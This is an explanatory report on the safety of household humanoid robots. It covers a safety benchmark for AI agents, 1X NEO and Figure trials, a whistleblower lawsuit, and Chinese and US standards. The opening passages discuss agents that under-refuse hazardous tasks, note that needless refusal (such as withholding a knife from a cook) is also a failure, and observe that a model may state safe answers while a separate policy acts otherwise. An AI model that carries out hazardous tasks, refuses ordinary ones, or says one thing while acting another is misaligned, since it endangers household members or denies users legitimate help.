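A larger problem is that the benchmark's questions bring up safety, whereas nobody in a home prompts the robot to think about a knife. A model may also give the right answer in words while a separate policy moves the arm. Google DeepMind wrote the test it uses to measure its own models' progress, so results from an outside laboratory with unpublished questions would be more convincing.

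SafeAgentBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, tests agents' plans rather than their opinions. Agents receive 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous, and can carry them out or refuse. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The language models behind those agents are now about two years old, and current ones would probably refuse more. But refusing is not always right. A cook may need a robot to hand over a knife, for example, so the model also has to judge who is asking and who else is in the room.

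### 1X's NEO

1X's NEO is a soft-covered humanoid for private homes. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that 1X planned to put it in American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Figure's robot, which the company is still testing, is about twice as heavy. The table gives the makers' own figures, though those for NEO come from a blogger's list in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026).

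| | 1X NEO | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 30 kg | 61 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Load | 8 kg per arm, lifts up to 70 kg | 20 kg |
| Energy at walking speed | 29 J | 44 J |

NEO's low mass is an advantage. If it fell from standing, it would release about 200 joules, roughly a fifth of the energy of a falling Digit 5. Its padding should also soften a blow. But 1X lists a running speed of 6.2 m per second, at which NEO would carry nearly 580 joules, about 20 times as much as when it walks. Mchunu notes that there is little independent evidence of sustained running. A household version does not need to run, and a safety-rated speed limit could keep it from running.

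A robot's payload gives a lower bound on the maximum force it can exert. To hold 8 kg, an arm must exert at least 78 N, which is more than the 65 N clamping limit for an adult's face. Lifting 70 kg takes about 690 N, or 340 N per arm if two arms share the load equally. The software would therefore have to distinguish a heavy box from a person and allow more force for the box.

According to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but the robot still can't do everyday chores reliably on its own. People therefore help to run it. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026), a Russian magazine article, reported in October that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

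A remote operator can recognise a toddler, a knife or a boiling pot, so remote operation deals with many hazards that depend on knowing what an object is. It works less well for sudden hazards. If sending the video and the command takes 0.2 s in total and the operator needs 0.7 s to react, a robot walking at 1.4 m per second covers about 1.3 m before it begins to stop. The connection can also fail, so the robot must be able to reach a safe posture on its own. Mielnik notes that letting operators steer a robot in someone's home also raises privacy concerns.

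Hours under remote control are also poor evidence about the learned policy that is supposed to replace the operator. They can show how NEO's body behaves in a home, such as how often it falls. But if an operator kept the robot away from the stairs for 10,000 hours, those hours don't show whether the policy would do the same.

### Figure's trials and lawsuit

Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reports that the company's robot completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Figure ran these trials itself, with its own VLA, and nobody has independently tested its home demonstrations. The company does not yet sell the robot to households. In November Adcock hoped that a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but he said Figure would sell to consumers only once safety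 and reliability were proven.

Whether a robot completes a chore doesn't show whether it acted safely. It might fail harmlessly by dropping a sock, or finish the washing-up but leave a knife on the edge of the table. Even if none of the 420 trials included a dangerous event, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events would be 3/420, or one in 140 trials. At that rate, a household that gave the robot ten chores a day could have a dangerous event every two weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take many more trials.

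Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court. According to Modern Robotics, no claim has yet been tested at trial.

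The claim about skulls is physically plausible because heavy robots easily broke bones in simulations by Haddadin and colleagues. Whether Figure's robot could fracture a skull in a home depends on its reflected mass, its speed near people and the safety functions that limit them. An outside laboratory could measure all of these before the trial.

Modern Robotics reports no injury in the 30 homes where Figure tested its robot, but that is too few homes to be reassuring. A certificate may also cover only some hazards. The certification Figure has sought for its battery, for example, concerns fire and electrical faults, not how the robot moves near a child.

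Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies training data. Cass argues that robots must learn continually from failures in cluttered homes, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building the systems for this. If a robot has to avoid a collision at the last moment, something went wrong earlier. iMerit would profit if makers bought more data, but Cass is right that robots need to learn from rare events. Last-moment protection is still necessary, because the first failure a robot learns from may injure a child.

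### China's plan for mandatory standards

China may soon set binding rules for humanoid robots. On December 2, 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation, open from December 3 to 9, on plans for nine mandatory national standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes the ethical design standard in most detail and lists mechanical and electrical safety among the other eight.

The ministry is consulting on whether to write these standards, so there are no mechanical limits to assess yet. A useful standard would set limits for contact with children, a maximum rate of falls and a test for what the robot does when someone pulls on it. A standard that only requires a risk assessment would leave most of these decisions to the maker, as ISO 13482 does.

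The plan for the ethics standard is more specific. Under it, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask the user to confirm intimate physical contact, and let the user turn off its emotional mode with one control. The plan would also ban designs that encourage emotional dependence and require each robot to have a code that nobody can alter, which could help investigators connect an injury to a particular robot and its software. These rules would matter most in the care of children and elderly people at home, which the plan mentions.

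The plans follow a broader proposal in August. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ones for testing and safety governance. Chinese companies have developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total by the ministry's count. Under Chinese law, companies may not make, sell or import a product that breaks a mandatory standard, so these rules could shape robots that families in other countries buy.

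### What binds makers in the United States

American law focuses mainly on what happens after a product is sold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, does not approve robots before they are sold, and it has no mandatory standard written for household humanoids. According to Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards*, many robot safety guidelines in the United States are voluntary, while governments in Europe and Canada increasingly require specific measures.

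UL 3300 is the main North American standard for service and consumer robots. Retailers or insurers may require it, but federal consumer law doesn't require manufacturers to follow either it or ISO 13482.

Makers must tell the CPSC within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency can then seek a recall. This works reasonably well for a cracked battery, which an engineer can find in every robot of the same batch. The rule is harder to apply to a learned policy that leaves a knife in the wrong place once in 10,000 chores, because engineers may be unable to reproduce the mistake, and the next software update may remove it or make it more common.

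An injured person can also sue. Following a voluntary standard helps a company defend its design, but the company can still be held liable. Potentially large damages give 1X and Figure a strong reason to be careful, although a court considers the robot's design only after someone has been hurt.
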